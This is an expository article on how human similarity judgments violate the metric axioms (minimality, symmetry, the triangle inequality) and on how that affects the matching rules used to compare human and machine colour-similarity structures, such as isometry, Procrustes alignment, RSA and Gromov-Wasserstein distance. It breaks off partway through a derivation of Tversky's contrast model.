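# Violations of the metric axioms in human similarity judgments, and what they mean for matching human and machine experience

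## Similarity judgments, distances and the structural approach to experience

A similarity judgment is a person's report of how alike two things are. Psychologists collect these reports to study how people classify objects, form concepts and generalise from one case to another. Most of their analyses represent each item as a point in a space, with points further apart the less alike the items seem. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgments break rules that all distances must satisfy. Some philosophers and neuroscientists now hold that the pattern of similarities among a person's experiences can identify those experiences, so that one could compare two people, or a person and a machine, by comparing their patterns. Tversky's argument matters for this work too, because much of it treats the patterns as sets of distances.

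### How researchers collect similarity judgments

The most direct method is to ask people to rate similarity with a number. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, showed people pairs of colours and had them rate each pair from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Because that is far too many for one sitting, each participant rated at most 162 pairs, and the researchers pooled the answers of 426 people with typical colour vision and, separately, of 257 colour-blind people. The resulting structures therefore describe groups, not individual participants.

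In other methods, such as triadic comparison, participants make choices. They see three items and say which of two is more like the third, or which is the odd one out. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected triadic judgments of 58 colours and fitted a separate three-dimensional space to each participant. A choice only orders the similarities (if one item is the odd one out, the other two are more alike than either is to it), so the researcher needs a model to turn many choices into numerical dissimilarities.

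A third family of methods infers similarity from errors and response times. If people often call two different stimuli "same", or often name one letter when they saw another, the experimenter counts the pair as similar. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, describes experiments in which participants had to pick out a target picture of one category among masking pictures of another. Participants took longer to detect cars among houses than faces among houses, which the experimenters took as a sign that cars and houses are experienced as more similar than faces and houses.

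The results usually end up in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per item, in which a larger number means less alike. Here is one with invented ratings of four colours on the 0–7 scale:

| | red | orange | yellow | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **orange** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| **yellow** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **blue** | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The dissimilarity matrix is symmetric about its diagonal if the experimenter asks about each pair only once and uses the answer for both entries, or averages the answers from the two orders. If the experimenter instead records the answers to "how similar is red to orange?" and "how similar is orange to red?" separately, the result is a directed dissimilarity, and the two halves of the matrix may differ.

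### The metric axioms

A dissimilarity need not be a distance. To count as a distance, or metric, a function *d* that gives a number to every pair of items has to satisfy three axioms:

- Minimality: *d(a,a)* = 0, and *d(a,b)* > 0 whenever *a* and *b* are different items. Only a thing and itself are at zero distance.
- Symmetry: *d(a,b)* = *d(b,a)*. The distance is equal in both directions.
- The triangle inequality: *d(a,c)* ≤ *d(a,b)* + *d(b,c)*. No detour is shorter than the direct route.

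Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, use this strict form of the first axiom. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, uses a slightly weaker form, in which no item is further from itself than from another: *d(a,b)* ≥ *d(a,a)* = 0.

The four invented colours satisfy all the metric axioms. For example, the distance from red to yellow is 3, which is less than the distance through orange, 2 + 2 = 4. If the participants had rated red and yellow 5 apart, their ratings would have violated the triangle inequality.

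The zeros on the table's diagonal are a substantive assumption when the data come from errors. Tversky points out that people do not call all pairs of identical stimuli "same" equally often, and that in recognition experiments they often identify an item as some other item more frequently than as itself. If the frequency of these responses measures similarity, minimality fails.

The axioms alone are also very weak. As Tversky notes, one can satisfy them by setting every distance between different items to 1. Red would then be as far from orange as from blue, so the distances would not describe colour similarity. A geometric model gets its content from the further assumption that the distances track the judgments, usually in a space with few dimensions.

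### From judgments to points

Multidimensional scaling is the standard technique for finding such a space. It starts from a dissimilarity matrix and searches for an arrangement of points, in a chosen number of dimensions, whose distances match the entries as closely as possible. The metric version uses the sizes of the dissimilarities. A simple form of it positions the points to minimize the sum of (*d(a,b)* − δ(a,b))² over all pairs, where δ(a,b) is the recorded dissimilarity and *d(a,b)* is the distance between the fitted points.

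The non-metric version, which the psychologist Roger Shepard introduced in 1962, uses only the order of the entries. If people find red and blue less alike than red and orange, the points for red and blue must be further apart than those for red and orange, by any amount. The procedure adjusts both the points and a rising curve that converts dissimilarities into distances. With many items, the order alone substantially restricts where the points can go, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of points. For example, 93 colours form 4,278 pairs of different colours.

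Whichever version a researcher uses, the resulting distances obey all three axioms because they are distances between points in a space, even if the original judgments did not. A violation in the judgments then shows up as a poor fit or an extra dimension, or is lost when the judgments are averaged beforehand. In the 2025 study of the 93-colour ratings, Kawakita and colleagues fitted points in 20 dimensions to each group's judgments and filled the matrix with the straight-line distances between those points, which guarantees that it satisfies the triangle inequality. An earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023), entered the average ratings directly, so its matrix is not guaranteed to satisfy the inequality.

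Where the data are similarities, such as rates of confusion, the researcher also needs a link function, an assumed formula that turns a distance into a similarity. The best known comes from Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that generalisation from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space:

*s(a,b)* = e^(−*k·d(a,b)*)

Here *s* is the similarity and *k* is a positive constant that sets the scale. Each additional unit of distance cuts the similarity by the same proportion, so if similarity is 0.5 at one unit, it is 0.25 at two and 0.125 at three.

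The link used to convert similarity to distance can determine whether the data violate an axiom. Suppose the similarity of *a* to *b* is 0.5, that of *b* to *c* is 0.5, and that of *a* to *c* is 0.1. With a straight-line link, *d* = 1 − *s*, the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the triangle inequality holds. With Shepard's law, scaled so that similarity halves with each unit of distance, the distances are 1, 1 and about 3.3, and the inequality fails.

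### Structuralism about experience

Structuralism about experience is the view that an experience's place in a pattern of relations to other experiences fixes its character, or can be used to identify it. On this view, what it is like to see red has to do with red being close to orange, further from yellow and very far from green. On the rival view, the felt qualities of experience (qualia) are simple, private and ineffable building blocks, and the relations that connect them do not make them what they are. *Structural qualia* (Loorits, 2014) sets out this rival view to describe what its opponents are arguing against.

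The view has stronger and weaker versions. Kob defends the search for matching structures as a method, and argues that one can pursue it without claiming that relations are all there is to an experience. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the current programme as characterising experiences by their relations and then looking for a physical system whose states stand in corresponding relations.

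One reason to start from similarity is that people can report it. Kleiner (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, grants that there may be aspects of experience that no method can identify across two people. He adds that the relations among them don't have this problem, and draws on a remark that goes back to the philosopher Moritz Schlick, that the form of experience seems communicable even where its content is not. For example, I can tell you that my red is more like orange than like blue, even though I can't tell you what my red is like.

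Similarity judgments also seem to follow experience more closely than they follow the stimulus. Visible wavelengths lie on a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but the colours people experience form a circle, because purple looks similar to both blue and red. Kob reports that brain responses to eight colours form such a circle in the visual area V4, whereas responses in V1, an earlier area that also carries information about colour, are arranged differently. For a structuralist, this makes V4 a candidate for the neural basis of colour experience and counts against V1. Kob also mentions that some researchers prefer similarity judgments to measures of discrimination because people may be able to discriminate finer differences than they experience.

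However, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell in 1928 that any two collections with enough members can share a structure if one is free to choose the relations. Structuralists answer by specifying the relations in advance. They use judged or experienced similarity on one side and distance between patterns of activity on the other.

With distances on both sides, "the same structure" acquires an exact meaning. Two sets of items have the same structure if there is an isometry between them, a one-to-one pairing *f* that keeps every distance unchanged:

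*d′(f(a), f(b))* = *d(a,b)* for every pair *a*, *b*

Real data never match this perfectly, so researchers measure how close two patterns come to a perfect match. There can also be more than one isometry between two patterns. In the table of four colours, swapping red and yellow while keeping the other two in place leaves every distance unchanged. Based on structure alone, one person's red could therefore correspond to another's yellow. If the yellow–blue distance were 6.5 instead of 6, the swap would no longer preserve every distance, and each colour could correspond only to itself.

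It is also unclear whether distances are part of experience at all. Kleiner and Ludwig consider a person who compares two colour chips with a third, the reference. The person may experience one chip as less similar to the reference than the other, and they argue that this "less similar" is itself part of the experience. It yields an order. But they doubt that anyone experiences two colours as a particular number of degrees apart, and conclude that a metric can only be an auxiliary tool. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) is more hopeful about distances. It formalises a theory that assigns each conscious system a space of possible experiences, where the distance between two points should mirror the similarity that the subject experiences. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument relies on introspection, and it still allows researchers to use distances as summaries. But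 it gives some reason to worry that an isometry requires agreement on numbers that come from the rating scale rather than the experience.

### The extension to machines

An isometry can hold between any two metric spaces, including one built from a neural network's activity. The network responds to each colour with a pattern of activity across its units. If each unit is treated as a dimension, each pattern is a point, and the distances among the points make up the network's representational geometry. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Taniguchi and colleagues to compare the relations among a model's internal representations with a human structure estimated from behaviour. If the two match and structuralism is right, the system's experience, if it has any, might have the same character as ours.

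In the 2023 colour study, Kawakita and colleagues asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same 93 colours, which they identified by the hexadecimal codes used on web pages. They then looked for the best pairing between the models' ratings and the human ones without using any colour labels. The pairing matched 91.4 per cent of the colours correctly for GPT-4 and 11.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

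This result concerns only the models' answers. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal states and say it remains unclear whether these resemble human ones. A model trained on a great deal of human writing about colour might reproduce human ratings without having any corresponding internal geometry for colour.

Even a perfect internal match would not show that the system experiences anything. Kawakita and colleagues (2025) treat matching structure between two people as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience, and the assumption that both sides have experiences is safe for people but not for a machine. On several theories that Kob reviews, a sensory state becomes conscious only through a further mechanism, such as broadcasting its content widely across the brain, so the same structure could exist without any experience. A commenter on the LessWrong post *is red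 for gpt 4 the same as red for you* argues that training an artificial network to reproduce human perceptions could plausibly give it a similar structure without its feeling anything.

### Tversky's challenge

All of this assumes that the human side of the comparison is a set of distances. Tversky found minimality doubtful, symmetry apparently false and the triangle inequality unconvincing. For example, people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and they may find Jamaica similar to Cuba and Cuba similar to Russia without finding Jamaica at all similar to Russia. He also argued that similarity changes with context, so the dissimilarity between two items need not be fixed.

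The word "asymmetry" has two meanings in this literature. In Tversky's sense, it means that *d(a,b)* and *d(b,a)* differ, in which case *d* is not a distance. When Kob writes that colour space has an asymmetric shape, he means that the solid of possible colours is lopsided, for instance because yellows can be lighter than blues. Such a solid can still obey the symmetry axiom, just as the distance between two towns on an irregular island is the same both ways. The change from 6 to 6.5 above made the pattern lopsided in this sense, provided one makes it in both halves of the table. A lopsided shape helps a structuralist because it reduces the number of ways one pattern can fit another.

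This is a problem from the start for anyone who wants to match a human pattern with a machine's. An isometry preserves distances, so if the judgments are not distances, the researcher must either convert them, and risk discarding part of what people reported, or define "the same structure" another way. The right choice depends on whether the violations belong to the experience or arise in the act of judging.

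## What each matching rule assumes about distances

Researchers mainly use four rules to compare a human pattern with a machine's: exact isometry, Procrustes alignment, correlation of dissimilarity matrices, and Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Not all of them require the human judgments to be distances. A rule may include the metric axioms in its definition, or the researcher may impose them earlier by turning the judgments into points. Sometimes only the machine's dissimilarities satisfy the axioms, because of the formula the researcher chose to compute them.

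In an invented example, people compare three items in pairs, in both directions, and a researcher measures the distances between a machine's internal states for the same items.

| Pair | People, forward | People, backward | People, average | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| *b*, *c* | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| *a*, *c* | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The human numbers violate symmetry, since *a* compared with *b* gives 2 and *b* compared with *a* gives 3. They also violate the triangle inequality, because the distance from *a* to *c* is 9, while the distance through *b* is 2 + 4 = 6. The machine's numbers satisfy all the axioms. Its distance from *a* to *c* is 7, which equals the distance through *b*, 3 + 4, so its three points lie on a straight line.

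### Exact isometry

The usual definition of an isometry starts from two metric spaces, so it assumes the metric axioms. Kleiner uses this definition in a model of colour experience. He treats the set of colour experiences as a smooth three-dimensional space with a metric, and counts two sequences of experiences as equivalent if an isometry maps each member of one to the corresponding member of the other.

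The equation at the heart of the definition, *d′(f(a), f(b))* = *d(a,b)*, doesn't use the axioms. It requires only that the number for one pair equals the number for the matching pair, and anyone can check that for any two tables of numbers. Chowdhury and Mémoli (2018), in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants*, apply the same condition to what they call networks, which are sets of items with a number for every ordered pair and a weight for every item. The numbers may differ by direction and may break the triangle inequality. Two networks are strongly isomorphic if some one-to-one pairing preserves every number and every weight. For finite tables with equal weights, this means that one can turn one table into the other by reordering its items:

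*H′* = *P H P*ᵀ

Here *H* and *H′* are the two tables, and *P* is a permutation matrix, which shuffles the rows and columns in the same way.

Suppose a second group of people judged three other items, and their six numbers were also 2, 3, 4, 3, 9 and 9, in corresponding places. The two groups' judgments would then have exactly the same structure, even though neither set forms a metric space. Tversky's violations are therefore evidence against the assumption that the structure is a metric space, but not against the idea that two structures can be the same. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues take advantage of this when they cite violations of symmetry and the triangle inequality in judgments of colours, faces and objects as a reason to describe experiences by directed relations instead of distances.

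A structuralist who gives up the metric can use a table of dissimilarities that differ by direction, but that table can never exactly match one from a machine with ordinary distances. Ordinary distances are symmetric, so the mismatch remains however the researcher pairs the items.

### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment compares two sets of points. The researcher writes the coordinates of the items into two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with one row per item, and shifts each set so that its centre is at the origin. The researcher then rotates and, if necessary, reflects one set to bring it as close as possible to the other:

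*P(X,Y)* = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

*Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve every distance among the points, so *P* is zero exactly when the two sets of points are isometric under the given pairing. If the sets have different numbers of dimensions, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the smaller matrix. *P* depends on overall scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out. An alternative measure, the angle between the two aligned matrices, does not depend on scale.

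A neural network already represents items as points, but for people, researchers have to construct the points from their similarity judgments, usually by multidimensional scaling. This step assumes the metric axioms before the alignment begins.

In the example, the researcher would first average the two directions, which removes the asymmetry. The averaged distances are 2.5, 3.5 and 9, which no three points can have. The closest fit by least squares puts the points on a line, at distances of 3.5, 4.5 and 8. The researcher then aligns human points at 0, 3.5 and 8 with machine points at 0, 3 and 7. Once both sets are centred, the squared Procrustes distance is only 0.5, so the match looks close to perfect. Only the poor fit between the human points and the judgments still shows the triangle violation, so anyone who reports a Procrustes distance should report that fit as well.

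The embedding step also assumes more than the three axioms. Suppose an item *o* is at dissimilarity 1 from each of *a*, *b* and *c*, which are all at dissimilarity 2 from one another. These numbers satisfy every axiom. But *o* must be the midpoint between *a* and *b*, since it is 1 from both and they are 2 apart. It must also be the midpoint between *a* and *c*, so *b* and *c* must be the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the contradiction. Such a pattern could occur when a typical member of a category is close to several members that have little in common.

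One can calculate the Procrustes distance without coordinates, from a table of inner products called a kernel matrix. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses an equivalence between the Procrustes distance and a distance between kernel matrices that are positive semi-definite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues. This still assumes that the items are points in a Euclidean space, because a kernel matrix is positive semi-definite only if it comes from such points. The kernel matrix computed from the dissimilarities 2.5, 3.5 and 9 has a negative eigenvalue, so it doesn't meet this condition.

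### Correlation of dissimilarity matrices

In representational similarity analysis, the researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of each dissimilarity matrix and correlates the two lists. With *D* for one matrix, *D′* for the other, and *m* and *m′* for their average entries, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

*r* = Σ(*D*ᵢⱼ − *m*)(*D′*ᵢⱼ − *m′*) / √[Σ(*D*ᵢⱼ − *m*)² · Σ(*D′*ᵢⱼ − *m′*)²]

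where each sum runs over all pairs with *i* < *j*. The triangle inequality plays no part in this formula. Symmetry comes in through the decision to use only half of the table, and leaving out the diagonal means that failures of minimality there have no effect.

For the averaged judgments in the example, *r* is 0.995. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, is exactly 1. If the researcher keeps all six directed judgments and enters each machine distance twice, *r* drops only to 0.985. All three correlations are high, even though the human data break two metric axioms and the machine distances satisfy them all.

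The rule assumes that the pairing of items is already known, and its tolerance means it can give a high score to systems that match only roughly. In the 2023 colour study, Kawakita and colleagues also compared ratings from people with typical colour vision to distances in RGB and LAB, two standard systems of colour coordinates. For each comparison, they computed both a rank correlation and the label-free matching rate.

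| Compared with human ratings | Rank correlation | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB's correlation is close to GPT-4's, but its matching rate is near the 1 per cent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 has a lower correlation than LAB but a higher matching rate, so the two rules rank the candidates in different orders.

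### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Kawakita and colleagues obtained the matching rates with Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which searches for the pairing itself. It minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D′*ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all allowed tables Γ. The entry Γᵢₖ says how much of item *i* in one system the researcher assigns to item *k* in the other. Each item starts with a fixed weight, usually the same for all, and Γ must distribute exactly that weight. The sum is small if items that are far apart in one system go to items that are about equally far apart in the other. A one-to-one pairing gives each item's whole weight to a single partner, but Γ may also split it among several.

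This formula doesn't use any of the metric axioms either; it compares entries as they stand. Mathematicians first defined the Gromov-Wasserstein distance for metric spaces with weights, and later removed the restrictions. Sturm dropped the triangle inequality in *The space of spaces* (2012), and Chowdhury and Mémoli extended the definition to directed data, explaining that the main proofs depend on the weights and not on the metric axioms. Some results don't carry over, such as those about the volume of a ball around a point, because "within distance 1 of *a*" has two meanings if distance depends on direction.

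In the example, each of the three items has weight 1/3, so each ordered pair counts for 1/9. If *a* goes to *a*, *b* to *b* and *c* to *c*, the squared differences add up to

(2 − 3)² + (3 − 3)² + (4 − 4)² + (3 − 4)² + (9 − 7)² + (9 − 7)² = 10

and the Gromov-Wasserstein sum is 10/9. If the researcher instead pairs *a* with *c* and *c* with *a*, the squared differences total 14. The remaining one-to-one pairings do worse still.

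With 93 items, there are too many possible pairings to try them all, and the search may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the solution with the lowest mismatch. Because the search can still miss the best solution, a failure to match can result from the search or from a real difference in structure.

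A researcher can still bring the axioms back in by embedding the human judgments first, as Kawakita and colleagues did in their 2025 study.

### What common machine measures obey

For machines, whether the metric axioms hold usually depends on which measure the researcher chooses. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) use the word "dissimilarity" because some measures in use are not distances in the mathematical sense.

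The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between two activity patterns, ‖*x* − *y*‖. It obeys all three axioms, provided that different stimuli produce different patterns. The Mahalanobis distance, √[(*x* − *y*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *y*)], where Σ is the covariance of the noise, gives less weight to directions in which the activity is noisy. It is the Euclidean distance after stretching the space, so it obeys the axioms too. Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

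Another common choice is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the patterns. It is symmetric but can violate the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the measure is 1 − cos 45° = 0.293 for each neighbouring pair and 1 − cos 90° = 1 for the outer pair, which is more than 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, show that this is a general problem. At small angles, 1 − cos θ grows faster than in proportion to θ, so when two small angles in a plane add up to a third, the value for the third exceeds the sum of the values for the other two. One minus a correlation has the same problem, because a correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean.

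They also give two remedies. One is the angle itself, which in the example is 45° for each pair of neighbours and 90° for the outer pair. The other is √[(1 − cos θ)/2], which gives 0.383 for the neighbours and 0.707 for the outer pair. Both obey the triangle inequality and put all pairs in the same order as 1 − cos θ does. A rank correlation therefore gives the same result with any of the three measures, but an isometry or Gromov-Wasserstein comparison can give different results. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) notes that one can't in general place points in a Euclidean space, even one with infinitely many dimensions, so that their straight-line distances equal the angles.

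When machine outputs are probability distributions, such as a language model's probabilities for the next word, a researcher may compare them using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), which measures how poorly *q* approximates *p*. The divergence depends on direction. With *p* = (0.5, 0.5), *q* = (0.9, 0.1) and natural logarithms, it is 0.51 from *p* to *q* and 0.37 from *q* to *p*. It can also violate the triangle inequality. The divergence from *p* to (0.7, 0.3) is 0.09 and from there to *q* is 0.15, for a total of 0.24, which is less than the 0.51 from *p* directly to *q*.

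| Measure | Zero only for identical patterns | Symmetric | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | yes | yes | yes |
| Mahalanobis | yes | yes | yes |
| Squared Euclidean | yes | yes | no |
| 1 − cosine | no | yes | no |
| Angle | no | yes | yes |
| Kullback-Leibler | yes | no | no |

Both angle-based measures are zero for patterns that point in the same direction, even if one pattern is much stronger than the other.

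So we may learn little about a machine from a violation in its table. The same three activity patterns break the triangle inequality under 1 − cosine and satisfy it under the angle. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024) offer a way to make the choice of measure less arbitrary, although they are writing about brains. They argue that a neural structure can be a candidate for the structure of experience only if later processes in the brain use it, so that it shapes what the person reports. By that standard, a researcher would need evidence that a network's later layers respond to the differences the measure picks up.

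### Distances between whole systems

In the literature on neural networks, "metric" has another sense that is easy to confuse with Tversky's. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) want a measure of distance between whole networks that satisfies symmetry and the triangle inequality. They represent each network by its responses to a full set of stimuli. The triangle inequality then means that if network A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

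Their measures have the same form as the Procrustes distance:

*d(X,Y)* = min over *T* of ‖*X* − *YT*‖

The researcher decides which transformations *T* to allow. Allowing all rotations and reflections gives the Procrustes distance. Allowing only reorderings of the units gives a stricter comparison, in which every unit needs a counterpart. The set of transformations has to form a group, so that one can undo or combine them without leaving the set, and each must leave distances unchanged. The triangle inequality then follows in one step. If *S* best aligns *Y* with *X*, and *T* best aligns *Z* with *Y*, then

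‖*X* − *ZTS*‖ ≤ ‖*X* − *YS*‖ + ‖*YS* − *ZTS*‖ = ‖*X* − *YS*‖ + ‖*Y* − *ZT*‖

because applying *S* to both *Y* and *ZT* doesn't change the distance between them. The best alignment of *Z* with *X* can only be closer than *ZTS*.

Representational similarity analysis does not guarantee that distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues applied it to recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and found violations in 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions. On artificial networks, a measure based on 1 minus an average correlation produced violations in about 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs. Taking the angle instead removes the violations, as it does for individual activity patterns.

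The axioms can hold for dissimilarities between stimuli and fail for dissimilarities between systems, or the reverse. A researcher can compute Euclidean distances between stimuli, which obey all the axioms, and then compare systems by 1 minus a rank correlation, which may not. In the other direction, *Axiomatic Construction of Hierarchical Clustering in Asymmetric Networks* (2013) defines a distance between networks that obeys the triangle inequality, although the dissimilarities inside each network need not be distances. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance has the same property if one takes the square root of the minimised sum. According to *Metrics for Parametric Families of Networks* (2025), it is zero exactly when two networks are weakly isomorphic, meaning they are the same after one merges duplicate items and adds up their weights.

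A proof that some measure is a metric on neural representations doesn't answer Tversky, because his objection concerns the dissimilarities between stimuli. But a structuralist still has a reason to care whether the axioms hold for distances between whole systems. Having exactly the same kind of experience is transitive. If my experience is the same as yours, and yours is the same as a third person's, then mine is the same as the third person's. Approximate matches aren't transitive, but the triangle inequality limits how much worse they get with each step. If a person is within 0.1 of one machine, and that machine is within 0.1 of another, the person is within 0.2 of the second machine.

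### Splitting the misfit

The squared misfit of 10 between the three-item judgments and the machine lumps together several kinds of disagreement. To separate them, write the table of human judgments, *H*, as the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, whose entries change sign when one swaps the items:

*S* = (*H* + *H*ᵀ)/2 and *K* = (*H* − *H*ᵀ)/2

*S* contains the averages 2.5, 3.5 and 9. *K* contains half the difference between the two directions for each pair: −0.5 and 0.5 for *a* and *b*, 0.5 and −0.5 for *b* and *c*, and 0 for *a* and *c*.

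If *A* is any symmetric matrix, the sum of the products *A*ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ is zero. Each pair of items contributes *A*ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ + *A*ⱼᵢ*K*ⱼᵢ, and since *A*ⱼᵢ = *A*ᵢⱼ and *K*ⱼᵢ = −*K*ᵢⱼ, the two terms cancel. In geometric language, symmetric and skew-symmetric matrices are orthogonal. The machine's table *M* is symmetric, so *S* − *M* is too. Expanding the square therefore leaves no cross term:

‖*H* − *M*‖² = ‖*S* − *M*‖² + ‖*K*‖² = 9 + 1

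The 1 comes from asymmetry in the human judgments, and no symmetric machine can reduce it. For any such machine, the 1 is the same for every one-to-one pairing of the items, so it can't affect which pairing fits best. The reversed pairing's total of 14, for example, splits into 13 + 1.

Part of the remaining 9 comes from the triangle violation. To calculate that part, we find the metric table closest to *S*, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. *A Projection Method for Metric-Constrained Optimization* (2018) calls this the metric nearness problem. The direct route of 9 exceeds the detour of 6 by 3. The sum of squared changes is smallest when the three distances share this excess equally, so each leg of the detour grows by 1 and the direct route shrinks by 1, which gives 3.5, 4.5 and 8. Each change appears in both halves of the table, so the squared changes add up to 2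 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6. For larger tables, *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) describes an algorithm that repeatedly repairs triangles one at a time and converges on the single best solution.

The distance from the repaired table to the machine's makes up the rest, which is 2 × (0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 3. This part was avoidable, because with distances of 3.5, 4.5 and 8 the machine's total misfit would have been 7, the lowest possible for any machine with metric distances. A researcher can calculate this minimum from the human data alone and judge each machine against it instead of zero.

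A machine's misfit could fall below 7 under a measure that isn't a metric. For instance, a suitably scaled 1 − cosine could give dissimilarities of 2.5, 3.5 and 9, which would reduce the misfit to 1. The improvement might come more from the formula than from any closer resemblance between the machine and people.

The misfit from asymmetry and the misfit from everything else always add up exactly to the total when the machine's distances are symmetric. The remaining 9 splits exactly into 6 and 3 here because the machine's direct route equals its detour. If the machine's distance from *a* to *c* had been 6 instead of 7, the total misfit would have been 20, with 1 from asymmetry, 6 from the triangle repair, 9 from the distance between the repaired table and the machine's, and 4 that belong to no single source. In general, the parts add up to at most the total.

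Noise makes all three numbers harder to interpret. If each of the six human entries had an independent random error with variance σ², the errors alone would add 3σ² to the asymmetry part on average. Errors with a standard deviation of about 0.58 rating points would therefore produce an average asymmetry part of 1 even if people's judgments did not depend on direction.

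## Testing whether similarity depends on direction

Random error makes almost any table of directed judgments slightly asymmetric. To test whether similarity really depends on direction, a researcher needs judgments of each pair in both orders, and enough of them to estimate the error. Many datasets record only one order. For the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used, for instance, judging both orders would have required 93 × 93 = 8,649 pairs instead of 4,371.

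### Collecting judgments in both orders

The wording of a question can give a comparison a direction. In "How similar is North Korea to China?", North Korea is the subject and China the referent. "How similar are North Korea and China to each other?" has no direction, so it is a useful control. If an asymmetry disappears with this wording, the directional wording probably contributed to it. Researchers can also create a direction by having people compare items with a fixed standard, or by showing the items one after the other.

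Showing the items one after the other makes their order clear, but people then have to compare one item with a memory of the other. It also doesn't establish which item is the subject, since people might judge how similar the first is to the second or how similar the second is to the first. The same data would show opposite asymmetries depending on which judgment they made. When the items appear side by side, people may still look at the left one first, so the researcher also has to swap the items' positions.

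Researchers also have to choose whether the same people judge both orders. If one group judges every pair in one order and another group judges them all in reverse, a group that happens to give higher ratings will produce a false asymmetry. Giving each group a mixture of orders avoids this. If the same people judge both orders, differences between raters matter less, but people may notice the repetition and either repeat their earlier answer or look for a reason to change it.

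*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated how similar the relation between two words was to the relation between two others, such as "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run". Each comparison received about 50 ratings in each order. When "angry : smile" comes first, people might think that an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted person doesn't want to run. When "exhausted : run" comes first, they might think that running makes a person exhausted, but smiling doesn't make a person angry. The ratings could then differ because people had different relations in mind, even if the similarity between any two particular relations is the same in both directions.

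The experimenters ran a separate significance test for each comparison, which becomes a problem with many pairs. At the usual 5 per cent level, about one in twenty tests of symmetric pairs gives a false positive. If all 4,278 pairs of different colours in the 93-colour set were symmetric, about 214 would still test as asymmetric. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 36 pairs, each would need p < 0.0014. A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

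A researcher who predicts which order of each pair will give the higher similarity can test the average difference across pairs instead of testing each pair separately. Without a prediction, the researcher can compare ‖*K*‖², the size of the skew-symmetric part of the table, with what noise alone would produce. If each entry is the average of *m* independent ratings, noise contributes only 1/*m* as much as it would with single ratings, but real ratings are not fully independent because each person gives many of them. If each person judged both orders, it is safer to swap the orders at random within each person's data, recalculate ‖*K*‖², repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often the shuffled data are at least as asymmetric as the real data.

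### The contrast model and the focusing hypothesis

Tversky also proposed a rule that gives the direction of the asymmetry. His contrast model represents each item by a set of features and calculates similarity as

*S(a,b)* = θ*f(A∩B)* − α*f(A−B)* − β*f(B−A)*

*A* and *B* are the sets of features of *a* and *b*. *A∩B* contains the features they share, *A−B* those that only *a* has, and *B−A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it. The salience of a whole item, *f(A)*, depends on factors such as its intensity, its familiarity and how much people know about it.

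Swapping the two items exchanges the distinctive features:

*S(b,a)* = θ*f(A∩B)* − α*f(B−A)* − β*f(A−B)*

Subtracting this from the first equation removes the shared features:

*S(a,b)* − *S(b,a)* = (α − β)[*f(B−A)* − *f(A−B)*]

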